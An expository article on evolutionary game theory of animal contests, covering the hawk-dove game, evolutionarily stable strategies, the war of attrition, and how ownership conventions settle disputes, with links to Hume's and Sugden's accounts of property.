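# Ownership conventions and mutual assessment: how contestants settle disputes without costly fights

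## Why contests waste what they are fought over

In the study of animal behaviour, a contest is a dispute between two individuals over something only one of them can have, such as a territory or a mate. The two may display at each other, wait, or escalate, which means turning to behaviour that risks injury or another serious loss. The time and energy they use and any injuries they suffer reduce the pair's combined gain from the dispute. Biologists developed evolutionary game theory in the 1970s from the mathematics of human conflict. It predicts how much time, energy and risk contestants will put into a dispute when natural selection has shaped their behaviour, and when they will settle it with very little of any.

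Research on this subject began with the question of why animals fight with restraint. In many snake species, males wrestle but never use their fangs. Mule deer bucks crash their antlers together furiously but do not attack a rival that turns away and exposes its flank. The horns of the Arabian oryx point so far backwards that two males must kneel with their heads between their knees to fight. *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (Maynard Smith and Price, 1973) collected these cases as oddities that needed explaining. Because the winner of such a fight gains mates or territory and so leaves more offspring, one would expect selection to have produced the most damaging weapons and a readiness to use them.

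Most biologists of the time explained the restraint by its benefit to the species. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, quotes as typical Julian Huxley's view that dangerous weapons are rare because their use "would militate against the survival of the species". The ethologist Konrad Lorenz held much the same view. But suppose that every member of a species fights gently and gives way to any rival that does not. An individual born willing to bite would win all its contests, and its descendants would spread whatever the effect on the species. Maynard Smith and Price thought selection between groups was effective only in rather special circumstances, so they looked for an advantage to the restrained animal itself.

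### A strategy that no mutant can beat

The idea of treating the problem as a game came largely from George Price, an American. *George Price's Contributions to Evolutionary Genetics* (Frank, 1995) recounts that he gave up an engineering job at IBM at 44 to work on evolution. Price sent *Nature* a manuscript on antlers and combat. John Maynard Smith reviewed it and judged it far too long for the journal. *John Maynard Smith and Evolutionary Game Theory* (Sigmund, 2005) reports that he then spent three months in Chicago turning its reasoning into a formal definition. The two men published together in 1973.

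Their central concept is the evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS: a strategy that, once common, no rare alternative can invade. A strategy here is a complete rule of behaviour, which an animal can inherit without understanding it, and payoffs measure the contest's effect on the expected number of offspring. Write E(I, J) for the payoff to an individual that plays I against an opponent that plays J. Then I is an ESS if, for every alternative J, one of these conditions holds:

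- E(I, I) > E(J, I), or
- E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J).

A rare mutant meets almost only I-players, so its success depends first on how well it does against them. If it does exactly as well as they do, its numbers can drift upwards by chance until mutants begin to meet one another. For strategy I to be an ESS, it must then do better against the mutant than the mutant does against itself. An ESS has to resist only the alternatives on the list, and the definition doesn't require it to be good for the population.

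Maynard Smith and Price simulated contests between animals using five strategies. The animals took turns, and on each turn could use a conventional tactic, use a dangerous one, or retreat. A dangerous move had a 10% chance of seriously injuring the opponent. An animal gained 60 points for winning, lost 100 for a serious injury and 2 for a scratch, and, if uninjured, gained up to 20 for the time saved by a short contest. A Hawk always used dangerous tactics. A Mouse used only conventional tactics and retreated if its opponent used a dangerous one. A Bully attacked but retreated if the opponent kept fighting. A Retaliator used conventional tactics unless attacked, in which case it attacked back. A Prober-Retaliator behaved similarly, but occasionally tried a dangerous move and kept attacking if it met no resistance. After 2,000 contests for each pairing, the average payoffs against two of the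 opponents were as follows.

| Strategy | Against Hawk | Against Retaliator |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 19.5 | 29.0 |
| Hawk | −19.5 | −18.1 |
| Bully | 4.9 | 11.9 |
| Retaliator | −22.3 | 29.0 |
| Prober-Retaliator | −20.1 | 26.9 |

Hawk is not an evolutionarily stable strategy, because a Mouse or a Bully does better among Hawks than the Hawks do. No strategy does better among Retaliators than Retaliator itself. Maynard Smith and Price concluded that limited fighting can benefit an individual, provided that it hits back when attacked.

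Retaliator was less stable than Maynard Smith and Price allowed. Retaliators and Mice never attack first, so each scores 29.0 against either type. The second condition for stability therefore fails, and Mice can drift into the population. By Maynard Smith and Price's own calculation, Prober-Retaliators replace Retaliators as the main type once Mice pass 7%. J. S. Gale and L. J. Eaves soon found another stable outcome, a mixture of Hawks and Bullies, which Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) accepted in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*. The final mix of strategies depends on the starting mix. In *Evolutionary Game Theory*, Jones (2008) followed two starting mixtures of the same three strategies in a simplified version of the game. One settled at two-thirds doves and one-third hawks, the other at 69% retaliators and 31% doves.

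Leimar and McNamara (2023) also raise a biological objection in *Game theory in biology*, a review of fifty years of work. They suspect that Price took the retaliator from Cold War theories of deterrence, and they doubt that deterrence keeps animal fights safe. They think the decisive factor is how much future reproduction a contestant puts at risk. Newly emerged honeybee queens, for example, fight to the death, and only one can inherit the colony. A loser with no prospects elsewhere gains nothing by withdrawing, even under threat of retaliation.

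### What fighting costs

A simpler model, the hawk-dove game, lets us calculate the waste. A contestant either escalates until it wins or is injured (hawk), or displays and retreats if its opponent escalates (dove). This two-strategy version appears in Maynard Smith and Parker, though many accounts credit it to the 1973 article. That article used "mouse" instead of "dove" because, according to Frank, Price objected to the word's religious significance. Let V be the value of winning and C the cost of losing an escalated fight. Each cell gives the payoff to the contestant named at the left.

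| | Opponent plays hawk | Opponent plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | (V − C)/2 | V |
| **Dove** | 0 | V/2 |

When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining V or losing C. When two doves meet, each has an even chance of gaining V, and by assumption neither loses anything in settling the contest.

If V is greater than C, hawk is the better choice against either opponent and everyone fights. If V is less than C, neither strategy can take over completely. A lone hawk among doves gets V where the doves get V/2, while a lone dove among hawks gets 0, which beats the hawks' negative average. The population comes to rest where the two do equally well. If opponents escalate with probability P, the payoffs are

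- for hawk, P(V − C)/2 + (1 − P)V
- for dove, (1 − P)V/2

and setting one equal to the other gives P = V/C. The mixture can consist of animals that each escalate some of the time, or of permanent hawks and permanent doves in the right proportion. Every strategy earns the same against it, so its stability rests on the second ESS condition. Against a mutant that escalates with some other probability q, the stable strategy earns C(P − q)²/2 more than the mutant earns against itself, and that quantity is positive for every q different from P.

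If V = 4 and C = 10, contestants play hawk 40% of the time, so two hawks meet in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of contests. Each of those fights reduces the loser's payoff by 10, so the expected loss is 1.6 per contest, or 40% of the prize. Hawks and doves both average 1.2, whereas contestants in a population that never fought would average 2. In general, the expected loss per contest is (V/C)² × C = V²/C, which is a fraction V/C of the prize.

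More dangerous weapons make contests less wasteful. If C rises from 10 to 40 while V stays at 4, contestants choose hawk only 10% of the time, fights break out in 1% of contests, and the expected loss falls to a tenth of the prize. The waste is greatest when the harm from losing a fight is about equal to the value of winning it, and contestants then destroy nearly all the value they compete for.

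### What waiting costs

The figure of 40% is too favorable to the doves, because it assumes they lose nothing in settling their own disputes. Maynard Smith asked how they would settle them. If two animals can only display, the one that stays longer wins. In this contest, called the war of attrition, both animals lose fitness until one quits. Each sets a maximum loss, m, that it will accept. The one with the lower m leaves first and gets −m. The winner has lost the same amount but gains the resource, worth V, so it gets V − m.

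No fixed m can be stable. In a population where everyone stops at the same point, a mutant that holds out slightly longer always wins. Raising the common limit does not help either, since above V/2 the average contestant loses more than it gains and a mutant that leaves immediately does better. Maynard Smith proved that the ESS is to vary, with persistence following an exponential distribution:

p(x) = (1/V) e^(−x/V)

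where x is the cost at which a contestant gives up. Under this distribution an opponent that is still displaying is always equally likely to quit in the next moment, however long the contest has already lasted. Staying on for a small extra cost δ buys a chance δ/V of winning V, and that chance is worth exactly δ. No length of persistence is therefore better than any other. One of the available choices is to leave at once, which yields nothing and costs nothing, so every choice must average zero. The two expected payoffs add up to V minus the costs of both sides, and since they add up to zero, the expected costs of the two sides together equal the prize. With V = 4 each side pays 2 on average, the winner as much as the loser.

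Maynard Smith explains that V measures the difference between winning and losing. For an item of food, V is the energy the loser must spend to find another one, rather than the energy the food contains. A population that spent as much energy on disputes over food as the food contained would starve. For a nesting territory, V is the difference between breeding there and breeding in the next-best habitat. Contests are still wasteful. A group would do best if its members gave up after a very short random time, but selection between individuals does not maintain this behaviour, because in such a group anyone who waited a little longer would win.

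The result also holds for contests between the extremes of pure waiting and all-out combat. Maynard Smith and Parker solved a game in which each contestant chooses how far to escalate, the fight rises to the lower of the two chosen levels, and the chance of injury grows with the level. When C is greater than V, the stable strategy is again a mixture that includes taking no risk and getting nothing, so the expected payoff is again zero. Their solution implies that someone is injured in a fraction V/C of contests. For V = 4 and C = 10, that means injuries in 40% of contests and an expected loss of 4 per contest, which equals the entire prize.

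The best early evidence for such mixtures came from Parker's dung flies. Males wait at cowpats for females to arrive, and their leaving times fit the exponential curve, with early and late leavers mating about equally often. Waiting males compete with many others at once, whereas a male that tries to seize a guarded female fights only her guard. Sigurjónsdóttir and Parker found in *Dung fly struggles* that these fights do follow the rules of a war of attrition, but that the attacker is almost always larger than the guard.

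### Differences that can settle a contest

Opponents in nature are seldom interchangeable, though all the losses calculated so far assume that they are. Huttegger and Zollman, discussing the limits of the ESS method, note that the standard test assumes a practically infinite population, random pairing, and two players with indistinguishable roles. Maynard Smith and Parker dropped the last assumption and asked what a difference between the contestants would change. They distinguished three kinds of difference, or asymmetry.

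- **Value of winning.** One contestant may have more to gain, or more to lose by giving up. A territory owner that has explored the ground, settled its boundaries and built a nest loses more by leaving than a newcomer does.
- **Fighting ability.** One contestant may be more likely to win if the dispute escalates, because of its size, its weapons or even its position, as when one insect already has a grip. Biologists call this ability resource-holding potential, or RHP. Parker (2019), in *So we all choose our own assessment rules?*, describes it as absolute fighting ability and treats it as a separate quantity from the value of the resource.
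- **Role alone.** One contestant may have arrived first and the other second, with no effect on what either stands to gain or on who would win a fight. This is an uncorrelated asymmetry. The other two are correlated asymmetries.

A difference in strength, in the value of the resource to each contestant, or merely in role can prevent this waste. Contestants of unequal strength can compare themselves before the dispute turns dangerous, and a rule as simple as "the owner keeps it" can settle the dispute without a fight. Maynard Smith and Parker offered no pure example of an uncorrelated asymmetry, a difference that affects neither value nor strength, since almost any real difference probably has some slight effect on one or the other. They studied the pure case because, if such a difference can settle a dispute, the peaceful settlement of a real dispute does not prove that the winner was stronger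 or had more at stake. In *Do Animals Respect Ownership?*, Maynard Smith (1989) compared settling a dispute this way to tossing a coin.

A difference between contestants can guide their behaviour only if they can perceive it. Two animals that differ in size but cannot tell which of them is larger will fight or wait as equals do. Maynard Smith and Parker expected that, without a cue both sides could read, contestants would continue to suffer injuries or lose time.

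## How an arbitrary role can settle a dispute

Suppose that two animals want the same territory and differ only in that one, the owner, arrived before the other, the intruder. Each knows its role, and each has been the owner in half of its contests. This uncorrelated asymmetry allows a strategy to specify a different action for each role. The bourgeois strategy, or ownership convention, is to escalate as owner and give way as intruder. The paradoxical convention is the reverse, to give way as owner and escalate as intruder.

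When everyone follows the ownership convention in the earlier hawk-dove game, with V = 4 and C = 10, an owner escalates and gets 4, while an intruder retreats and gets 0. A rare hawk also gets 4 as owner, but as intruder it attacks an owner that fights back, and averages (4 − 10)/2 = −3. A rare dove does worse as owner because it only displays, so the intruder displays too and each wins half the time. The payoffs against this population are as follows.

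| Strategy | As owner | As intruder | Average | General formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership convention | 4 | 0 | 2 | V/2 |
| Dove | 2 | 0 | 1 | V/4 |
| Hawk | 4 | −3 | 0.5 | (3V − C)/4 |
| Paradoxical convention | 2 | −3 | −0.5 | (2V − C)/4 |

The ownership convention always does better than dove or the paradoxical convention. It does better than hawk if V/2 is greater than (3V − C)/4, which simplifies to C > V. A mutant that randomises, escalating with probability r as owner and s as intruder, falls short of the convention by (1 − r)V/4 + s(C − V)/4, which is zero only if the mutant follows the convention itself. If V is greater than C, an intruder gains on average even from a fight, so everyone escalates whatever their role.

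Two followers of the convention never both escalate, so they don't fight and they avoid the loss of 1.6 per contest that fights cause in the population without roles. Contestants average 2, as much as in a population of doves. A single hawk would prosper among doves, but among followers of the convention it earns a quarter of what they do.

The convention can also spread through a population that ignores roles. In the stable mixture of hawk and dove both earn 1.2, so a rare follower of the convention, which plays each half the time, earns 1.2 as well. When two followers meet, they average 2, whereas a member of the old population averages only 0.8 against a follower. The mixture therefore fails the second ESS condition, and Maynard Smith and Parker concluded that it is no longer stable once contestants can see their roles. (The same arithmetic favours the paradoxical convention, which is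 equally stable when the roles differ in nothing else.)

Contestants need not hold the two roles equally often. Yee (2018), in *Ownership and Trade from Evolutionary Games*, lets an individual be the owner in any fraction f of its contests. Followers of the convention then earn fV on average, and the convention remains stable for every f between 0 and 1 as long as C exceeds V. With f = 0.1, a follower earns only 0.4, but a hawk in its place would earn −2.3. Finding out who the owner is may lower a contestant's payoff. Geritz (2011), in *Evolution and the Theory of Games*, calculated how large this loss can be before contestants do better by playing hawk or dove regardless of role. In the example, the limit is 1, a quarter of the prize.

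### What the model proves

In the model, the rule is stable even when contestants do not differ in strength or in how much they value the resource. Maynard Smith and Parker did not deny that real contestants differ in both, but they argued that a convention can settle a dispute without those differences.

Even a cue that looks like a measure of strength may be working as an arbitrary role, which complicates the study of real animals. Maynard Smith and Parker point out that rams could settle disputes by comparing horns even if horn size had no bearing on who would win a fight, as long as both rams could see accurately whose horns were larger.

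The model assumes that the genes behind a strategy do not affect how often an animal is the owner. It also does not explain how a population comes to use one cue out of the many available.

### Why a stable rule cannot randomise

In the hawk-dove game without roles, the stable strategy was to escalate some of the time. *A Note on Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Asymmetric Animal Conflicts* (Selten, 1988), first published in 1980, proves that if two opponents always have different roles, an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) must prescribe a definite action in each role. A strategy of escalating only some of the time in either role is therefore not stable.

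Geritz gives a short proof. In a stable population where intruders escalate, for example, 40% of the time, escalating and giving way must give intruders the same payoff, or selection would favour whichever had the higher payoff. A mutant that always escalates as an intruder but behaves like everyone else as an owner therefore gets the same payoff as the others. The first ESS condition fails, so stability depends on what happens when mutants meet.

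In the game without roles, meetings between mutants kept the mutant rare, because two animals that escalated too often injured each other. With roles, a mutant intruder meets only owners, and mutant owners behave just like ordinary ones. So the mutant does no worse among its own kind, and nothing stops its numbers from drifting upwards.

The drift soon changes which strategy does best. If intruders escalate more than 40% of the time, owners do better to give way, and intruders then do better to escalate every time. If intruders escalate less than 40% of the time, owners do better to escalate and intruders to give way. A small chance change in either direction therefore leads the population to one of the two conventions.

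Selten's theorem holds even if a contestant has incomplete information about its opponent's role. It does not cover contests in which both sides can hold the same role, such as when each believes it is the owner. It also depends on the definition of stability. *Dynamical stability of evolutionarily stable strategy in asymmetric games* (2024) describes a weaker definition that Cressman proposed later, under which a stable strategy must outperform mutants in at least one role and can still randomise.

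### The same rule in a waiting contest

Maynard Smith had already found that roles can settle a war of attrition, in which the contestants can only wait. The owner is prepared to stay until the cost reaches some level M greater than the resource's value, V, and the intruder leaves at once, so every contest ends immediately. Contestants gain V/2 on average, compared with zero in a war of attrition without roles.

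Suppose the prize is worth V = 4 and the owner will wait until its cost reaches M = 5. An intruder that outlasts the owner incurs a cost of 5 for a prize worth 4, and one that waits for a shorter time incurs some cost and gets nothing. A mutant could also ignore roles and wait for a random time, following the stable strategy for the game without roles. It would win whenever it was the owner, but lose so much as an intruder that its average payoff would be V·e^(−M/V), or about 1.15, compared with 2 for the convention.

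### A threat that owners almost never carry out

Intruders leave because owners would otherwise fight or wait, so when everyone follows the convention, no owner has to do either. In the hawk-dove game, the convention holds even if a few owners would give way or a few intruders would fight. An intruder does better by giving way as long as more than a fraction V/C of owners would fight (40% in the example), and an owner does better by escalating as long as less than that fraction of intruders would fight.

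An owner that knew its opponent would fight would do better to leave and get 0 instead of −3. Owners remain aggressive because they seldom meet such an opponent and because selection favors them over owners that only display. An owner that only displays gives the intruder an even chance of winning, and so loses half the prize on average.

In the war of attrition, an owner has no such penalty for being less persistent. Whether it is prepared to bear a cost of 5 or only 1, it gets the territory at once because the intruder leaves. In *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*, Parker and Rubenstein (1981) call what an animal does when it does fight its reserve strategy. Animals in a population that follows a convention normally don't use this strategy, so selection cannot keep it from drifting. If the cost that owners are prepared to bear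 drifts down from 5 to 3, an intruder that stays can win a territory worth 4 at a cost of 3, and the convention starts to break down.

An intruder sometimes fights when it should retreat, because of a mutation or because it has mistaken its role. The owner then has to use its reserve strategy, so selection can act on how long the owner persists. Parker and Rubenstein found that this occasional selection is enough to adjust the reserve strategy, and that after the adjustment, any difference in strength or value decides the contest. The only stable rule left is for the weaker side, or the side with less to gain, to retreat.

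Often one contestant is stronger and the other has more to gain. For such contests, Parker and Rubenstein divide the value of the prize to each contestant, V, by the rate at which that contestant accumulates losses during the contest, K. The contestant with the higher V/K should fight on and the other should retreat. If a prize is worth 4 to an animal that loses 1 a minute, the animal can wait four minutes before its losses equal the value of the prize. An opponent that values the prize at 6 but loses 2 a minute reaches that point after three minutes, so it should retreat even though it wants the prize more.

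This leaves less room for arbitrary rules, but still some. When the two sides are nearly matched, an animal gains little from judging more accurately which has the higher ratio. Parker and Rubenstein found that "owner wins" may become the rule in such contests if owners tend to have the higher ratio and an individual cannot tell when it would benefit from making an exception. Ownership is then a rough guide to a real difference that the contestants cannot measure well enough to use directly.

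### When neither side knows what the prize is worth to the other

In the models so far, each contestant knows how much its opponent stands to gain. Nalebuff and Riley (1985), in *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition*, studied waiting contests in which contestants lack this information. For example, an animal knows how hungry it is but can't see how hungry its opponent is. The two contestants belong to visibly different classes, such as old and young. Nalebuff and Riley found a continuum of equilibria, which are pairs of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. These range from equal treatment of the two classes to almost complete deference by one to the other.

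Expectations about each class sustain these outcomes. Staying for another moment takes time, and it benefits an animal only if the opponent quits in that moment. If one class has a reputation for stubbornness, only an animal that wants the prize very much gains by waiting for a member of that class to quit. Members of the other class therefore tend to leave early, so members of the first class lose little time by being stubborn.

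Nalebuff and Riley work out the case in which valuations in both classes are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Let a be the valuation at which a member of the aggressive class gives up at a given moment, and b the valuation at which a member of the passive class gives up at the same moment. In every equilibrium

b/(1 − b) = R × a/(1 − a)

where R is a constant that can take any value from 1 upwards. If R is 1, equally hungry animals wait equally long. If R is 9, an aggressive animal with a valuation of 0.5 waits as long as a passive one with a valuation of 0.9, and the aggressive class wins about 82% of contests, although its members want the prize no more on average.

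Complete deference is not evolutionarily stable in this model, because of a problem that also concerned Parker and Rubenstein. If animals in the passive class always left at once, an aggressive animal willing to wait only briefly would do as well as one willing to wait forever. Nalebuff and Riley therefore expect pecking orders in which lower-ranking animals sometimes seriously challenge higher-ranking ones.

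They also describe a change to the model that removes the arbitrary outcomes. Suppose there is a small probability that an animal, once in a contest, becomes enraged and never gives in. Only one equilibrium then remains, and it ignores class if valuations are distributed alike in the two classes. An arbitrary rule in a waiting contest can therefore depend on the complete absence of such animals, which is a strong assumption. The hawk-dove convention is more robust, tolerating up to 40% reckless intruders in the example. An intruder there also cannot test the owner briefly at little risk, because any attack risks the full loss of 10.

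### Roles as a shared signal

The game theorist Robert Aumann introduced a more general form of the same idea in 1974. Before a game begins, each player receives a recommendation that depends on some event outside the game. If no player can gain by ignoring its own recommendation while the others follow theirs, the arrangement is a correlated equilibrium. A traffic light works this way. A driver who sees red expects the crossing traffic to have green, so has good reason to stop even if no police are watching.

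In the hawk-dove game, two players could use a fair coin to decide which of them escalates and which gives way. If the other player keeps to their role, the player assigned to escalate gets 4 by doing so and 2 by merely displaying, while the player assigned to give way gets 0 by doing so and −3 by fighting, so neither gains by deviating. If each player instead decided independently to escalate 40% of the time, both would escalate in 16% of contests and both would hold back in 36%. The coin prevents both outcomes. Ownership can replace the coin because the order of arrival also gives the two players opposite roles.

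When roles have no effect on payoffs, the patterns of behaviour that an ESS can produce are exactly the correlated equilibria that treat the two players alike and in which disobeying the signal always lowers a player's payoff. Animals inherit their best reply rather than calculating it as Aumann's players do, but in both cases the two sides need a signal to coordinate them.

### Property as a convention

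The philosopher David Hume described human property in similar terms in *Of the origin of justice and property* (1740). He argued that people leave one another's goods alone because each sees that this is in their interest as long as others do the same. They need no promise to do so, just as two men rowing a boat keep time without one. Respect for possession "arises gradually, and acquires force by a slow progression", as people experience the trouble that comes from breaking the rule. Waldron and Penner (2026) observe in *Notes to Property and Ownership* that philosophers often treat this account as the model for conventions in general.

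Hume also argued that such a rule should ignore who would make the best use of a thing, because several people may have equally good claims of that kind and everyone is biased in judging them. A rule based on those claims would cause the quarrels it was meant to prevent. In *Of the rules, which determine property*, he thought that people founding a society would let everyone keep what they already held. He suspected that imagination, more than public benefit, fixes most rules of this sort, because the mind passes easily from the idea of having a thing to the idea of owning it.

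Hume knew that a cue can fail to settle a dispute. In a story he retells, two Greek colonies each sent a messenger to find out whether the inhabitants of a nearby city had left. They had, and the messengers raced to claim the city. The slower runner, seeing that he would lose, threw his spear and fixed it in the gates before his rival arrived. Hume believed that nothing could decide which colony owned the city.

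The economist Robert Sugden used game theory to examine Hume's claim. In *Property*, Sugden (2005) asks whether self-enforcing property rules could evolve without law among purely self-interested people. A fishing village on the Yorkshire coast once had such a rule for driftwood. The first person onto a stretch of shore after high tide could gather the wood into piles and mark each as taken by placing two stones on top. The claim lapsed if the pile was still there after two more high tides. Laws can rest on conventions too. In *Spontaneous Order*, Sugden (1989) notes that British drivers who ignore the laws on seat belts, and even on drunken driving, still usually keep to the left.

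The hawk-dove model supports Hume's view that self-interest can maintain respect for possession without promises, but it gives a different reason for restraint. In Hume's account, people leave others' goods alone because they expect the same in return. The intruder in the model holds back because the owner would fight, and it would hold back even if it never expected to own anything.

Researchers dispute whether ownership began as an arbitrary convention. *Convention and the Origins of Ownership* (2022) argues that if it had, ownership should be less common than it seems to be. In models where individuals interact through changing networks, populations tend towards rules against ownership. Ownership rarely evolves when the stakes are low, which is when it is a true convention. High stakes make it the predominant rule, but it is then no longer arbitrary. The article proposes that a norm can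 be conventional today even though it arose in circumstances that favoured owners for other reasons.

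## Why intruders do not win by convention

Ownership could settle disputes just as well in favour of the intruder as the owner. Under the paradoxical convention, owners give way and intruders escalate. Swapping the roles doesn't change the average payoffs calculated for the ownership convention. With V = 4 and C = 10, followers still average 2 and every rare mutant still earns less, so "intruder wins" is stable when C > V, just as "owner wins" is.

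Biologists have repeatedly found that animals let the first finder of a valuable resource keep it, and they have found almost no species in which owners routinely give it up to intruders. If "owner" and "intruder" were mere labels, we would expect the two conventions to be about equally common.

### The candidates in nature

The best-known candidate for a convention that intruders win is *Oecobius civitas*, a small Mexican spider that lives in groups and hides in crevices. J. W. Burgess described its behaviour in *Scientific American* in 1976. A disturbed spider may run into a crevice that another spider occupies. The resident darts out without attacking and looks for a new refuge, where it may displace a third spider. Within seconds, many members of the group can change places.

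The disturbed spiders in Burgess's account seem to follow the paradoxical convention, because the same spider gives way as owner and moments later takes over as intruder. But a convention also requires that the intruder would fight if the owner stayed, which cannot be observed if the owner always leaves. The owner might instead leave because a spider rushing in signals danger nearby, or because empty crevices are close and the refuge is not worth defending. Burgess's account cannot distinguish these explanations from a convention, so it is weak evidence for one.

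The tropical American spider *Parawixia bistriata* builds individual webs on a shared scaffolding of silk, and a resident bounces when another spider walks too near. According to *Bourgeois Behavior and Freeloading in the Colonial Orb Web Spider Parawixia bistriata*, 93% of these encounters ended with the intruder leaving without a fight. Living in groups therefore does not by itself lead residents to give way to intruders.

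Closer study did not support a second candidate, the parasitic wasp *Goniozus legneri*. Females compete for the hosts on which they raise their young, and early reports suggested that intruders sometimes won paradoxically. Bentley, Hull and colleagues (2009), in *The elusive paradox*, took account of the wasps' body size and of the host's value to each, which depends on how far the owner's brood has developed. They found that being the owner or the intruder had only a weak effect on who won. Differences in size and host value also influenced the outcome, generally in the direction common sense suggests.

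### A small difference in value

Real owners and intruders seldom have exactly the same amount at stake. Maynard Smith and Parker showed that this difference can determine which convention a population adopts, even though both conventions would be stable. They showed this for the war of attrition, in which the contestant that waits longer wins.

Suppose a territory is worth 5 to its owner, which has already built a nest there, and 3 to an intruder. Animals that ignore roles wait for random times suited to the average value, 4. Against such an opponent, staying on for a small extra cost δ buys a chance δ/4 of winning. That chance is worth 5δ/4 to an owner, which is more than it costs, and only 3δ/4 to an intruder, which is less. A mutant that persists as owner and leaves at once as intruder therefore gains. If it is prepared to bear a cost of M as owner, its average payoff is

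(V_owner − V_intruder)/4 × (1 − e^(−M/V̄))

where V̄ is the average of the two values. With M = 5 this comes to 0.36 per contest, while the rest of the population averages zero. A mutant that persists only as intruder averages −0.36 and dies out. The hawk-dove game favours the same side. With these values and C = 10, a mutant that follows the ownership convention earns 0.25 more than a population that ignores roles, and a paradoxical mutant earns 0.25 less.

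Once everyone follows the paradoxical convention, however, the difference in value no longer helps owners. If intruders are prepared to lose 6 in a contest, an owner that outlasts one also loses 6, for a territory worth 5. A paradoxical rule can also be stable when contestants differ in strength. For V = 4 and C = 10, a rule that the stronger animal gives way is stable as long as the stronger would win less than about 71% of fights, because it then loses more than it gains on average by fighting an opponent that will not back down.

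The explanation therefore depends on where a population starts. If its ancestors ignored roles, it will evolve the common-sense rule, but if they already gave way to intruders, a modest difference in value will not change that. Maynard Smith and Parker thought the common-sense rule would evolve from a wider range of starting points. They considered paradoxical rules unlikely in nature but did not rule them out.

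The mutant's advantage is also smaller when the territory's value to the two contestants is closer. If the territory is worth 4.1 to the owner and 3.9 to the intruder, the mutant's gain falls from 0.36 to less than 0.04, and in a small population chance may matter more. The argument does not always favour owners. A starving intruder may value food more than an owner that has just eaten, and the common-sense rule is then for the owner to leave.

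### Attachment to possessions

People often demand more to give up something than they would pay to get it, which economists call the endowment effect. In *The evolution of private property*, Gintis (2007) models this effect as respect for property where there are no courts or police, and compares it to the respect many animals show for a territory's occupant.

Econlib (2013) quotes a passage from the article about nesting sparrows. A second pair, as strong as the builders and with as much to gain from the territory, would have an even chance of winning it in a battle, so why should any pair build a nest when it could steal one? Gintis notes that if stealing were the better strategy, there would be no nests and so no sparrows, but that this only deepens the puzzle. The harm to sparrows as a whole doesn't explain what stops an individual pair from stealing. The endowment effect supplies a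 reason. If owners value a nest more than intruders do, they will fight harder for it, and intruders do better to look elsewhere. Animals that can expect to keep what they build also have more reason to build.

However, attachment benefits an owner only if it makes intruders back down. In a population where intruders already win by convention, an owner too attached to its nest to leave would have to fight, and would average −3 in the hawk-dove example. Selection in that population would favour owners that gave up their possessions easily. The endowment effect may therefore be how animals and people follow the ownership convention, in which case something else must explain why they adopted it.

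The economist Hodgson separately objects to the word "property". Hodgson accepts that feelings of possession are deep-rooted, but distinguishes possession, which is control of a resource, from property. On this view, a sparrow's hold on its nest can help explain why people cling to things, but not legal ownership.

### Taking the same territory back and forth

Another argument against the paradoxical convention concerns animals that meet repeatedly. When an intruder takes a territory, the former owner becomes the intruder and takes it back at the next meeting, so the two keep changing places. Biologists call this infinite regress. Each animal has the territory half the time, but both lose some of its benefit by repeatedly moving out and settling in again. If each exchange reduces their combined benefit by 1, a territory worth 4 yields only 3 between them.

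This waste does not necessarily make the convention unstable. An owner that refuses to leave must fight an intruder that is ready to escalate. Even if the owner wins, the same intruder may attack again when they next meet. Refusing benefits the owner only if it saves more on later moves than it loses in these fights.

The mathematics partly supports the argument. The ownership convention is the only stable one if the same two animals are likely enough to meet again and fighting is costly enough. Both thresholds depend on the costs of taking over a territory and of giving one up. If either condition fails, the paradoxical convention can remain stable despite the waste. Allowing for mixed populations also produces partial respect for ownership, with intruders deferring in only some contests. Respect can grow from nothing to any level as repeated meetings become more likely and fights more costly.

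The paradoxical convention does even better when animals face a new opponent each time but keep their role from one contest to the next. In one such model, animals need a site to reproduce, and the stable strategy depends on how scarce sites are, how harmful fighting is and how likely an animal is to die before the next contest. If sites are scarce or fighting does little harm, animals fight whatever their role. If sites are plentiful or fighting is very harmful, they can settle disputes by convention. Intruders win by convention when resource-holding potential is low, and owners win only when it is high enough. The required level rises as sites become scarcer. The infinite regress argument is weaker here because an animal that gives up a site does not face the same opponent again and, where sites are plentiful, can take another.

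### One possessor, several claimants

A thing usually has only one possessor, but several others may want it. The two-player game leaves this difference out. If all the claimants escalate, they also fight one another, so when fighting is damaging, not all of them will escalate under a convention that favours claimants. A lone possessor has no rival in its own role, so it can escalate every time under a convention that favours possessors.

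If members of a population usually choose the best response to what others are doing but occasionally make mistakes, enough mistakes in a row can tip the population from one convention to the other. Over a very long period, the population spends most of its time in the convention that takes more mistakes to upset. In a contest between two players, both conventions are equally hard to upset. With several claimants and costly fights, the convention that favours claimants is easier to upset, because fewer claimants escalate to begin with and so fewer mistakes are needed before possessors do better to resist.

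If the losses from fighting are small relative to the value of the prize, the result reverses and the claimants win. Respect for possession should then be common for things of little value and rare for the most valuable ones.

The explanation also does not cover cases where a single intruder approaches a single owner, as in many animal contests, and it does not predict how soon a population will switch. In a large population, it may take an extremely long time for enough mistakes to accumulate, and the population keeps its original convention until they do.

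### A reputation for fighting back

Owners may also deter intruders by becoming known for resistance. Berger and De Silva (2021), in *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information*, studied a game in which a challenger first decides whether to take an owner's resource and the owner then decides whether to yield or fight, whereas in the hawk-dove game both choose at the same time. Once challenged, the owner does better to yield, because yielding gives it 0 and fighting gives it an average of −3 in the running example. A challenger that expects the owner to yield will take the resource.

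Reputation can change the outcome. Suppose a challenger can pay a small cost, a, to find out whether the owner fought or yielded the last time someone took its property. If a share f of owners always fight and the rest always yield, the challenger's choices have these average payoffs:

- leaving the resource alone, 0
- taking it without checking, 4(1 − f) − 3f
- checking, and taking only from an owner that yielded, 4(1 − f) − a.

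With a = 0.2, checking is a challenger's best choice when about 7% to 95% of owners fight. Owners known to fight then keep their property, so fighting spreads. Once nearly all owners fight, checking is no longer worthwhile, and challengers leave property alone without it. Berger and De Silva found that populations reach this state from most starting points, as long as checking is a small burden compared with fighting.

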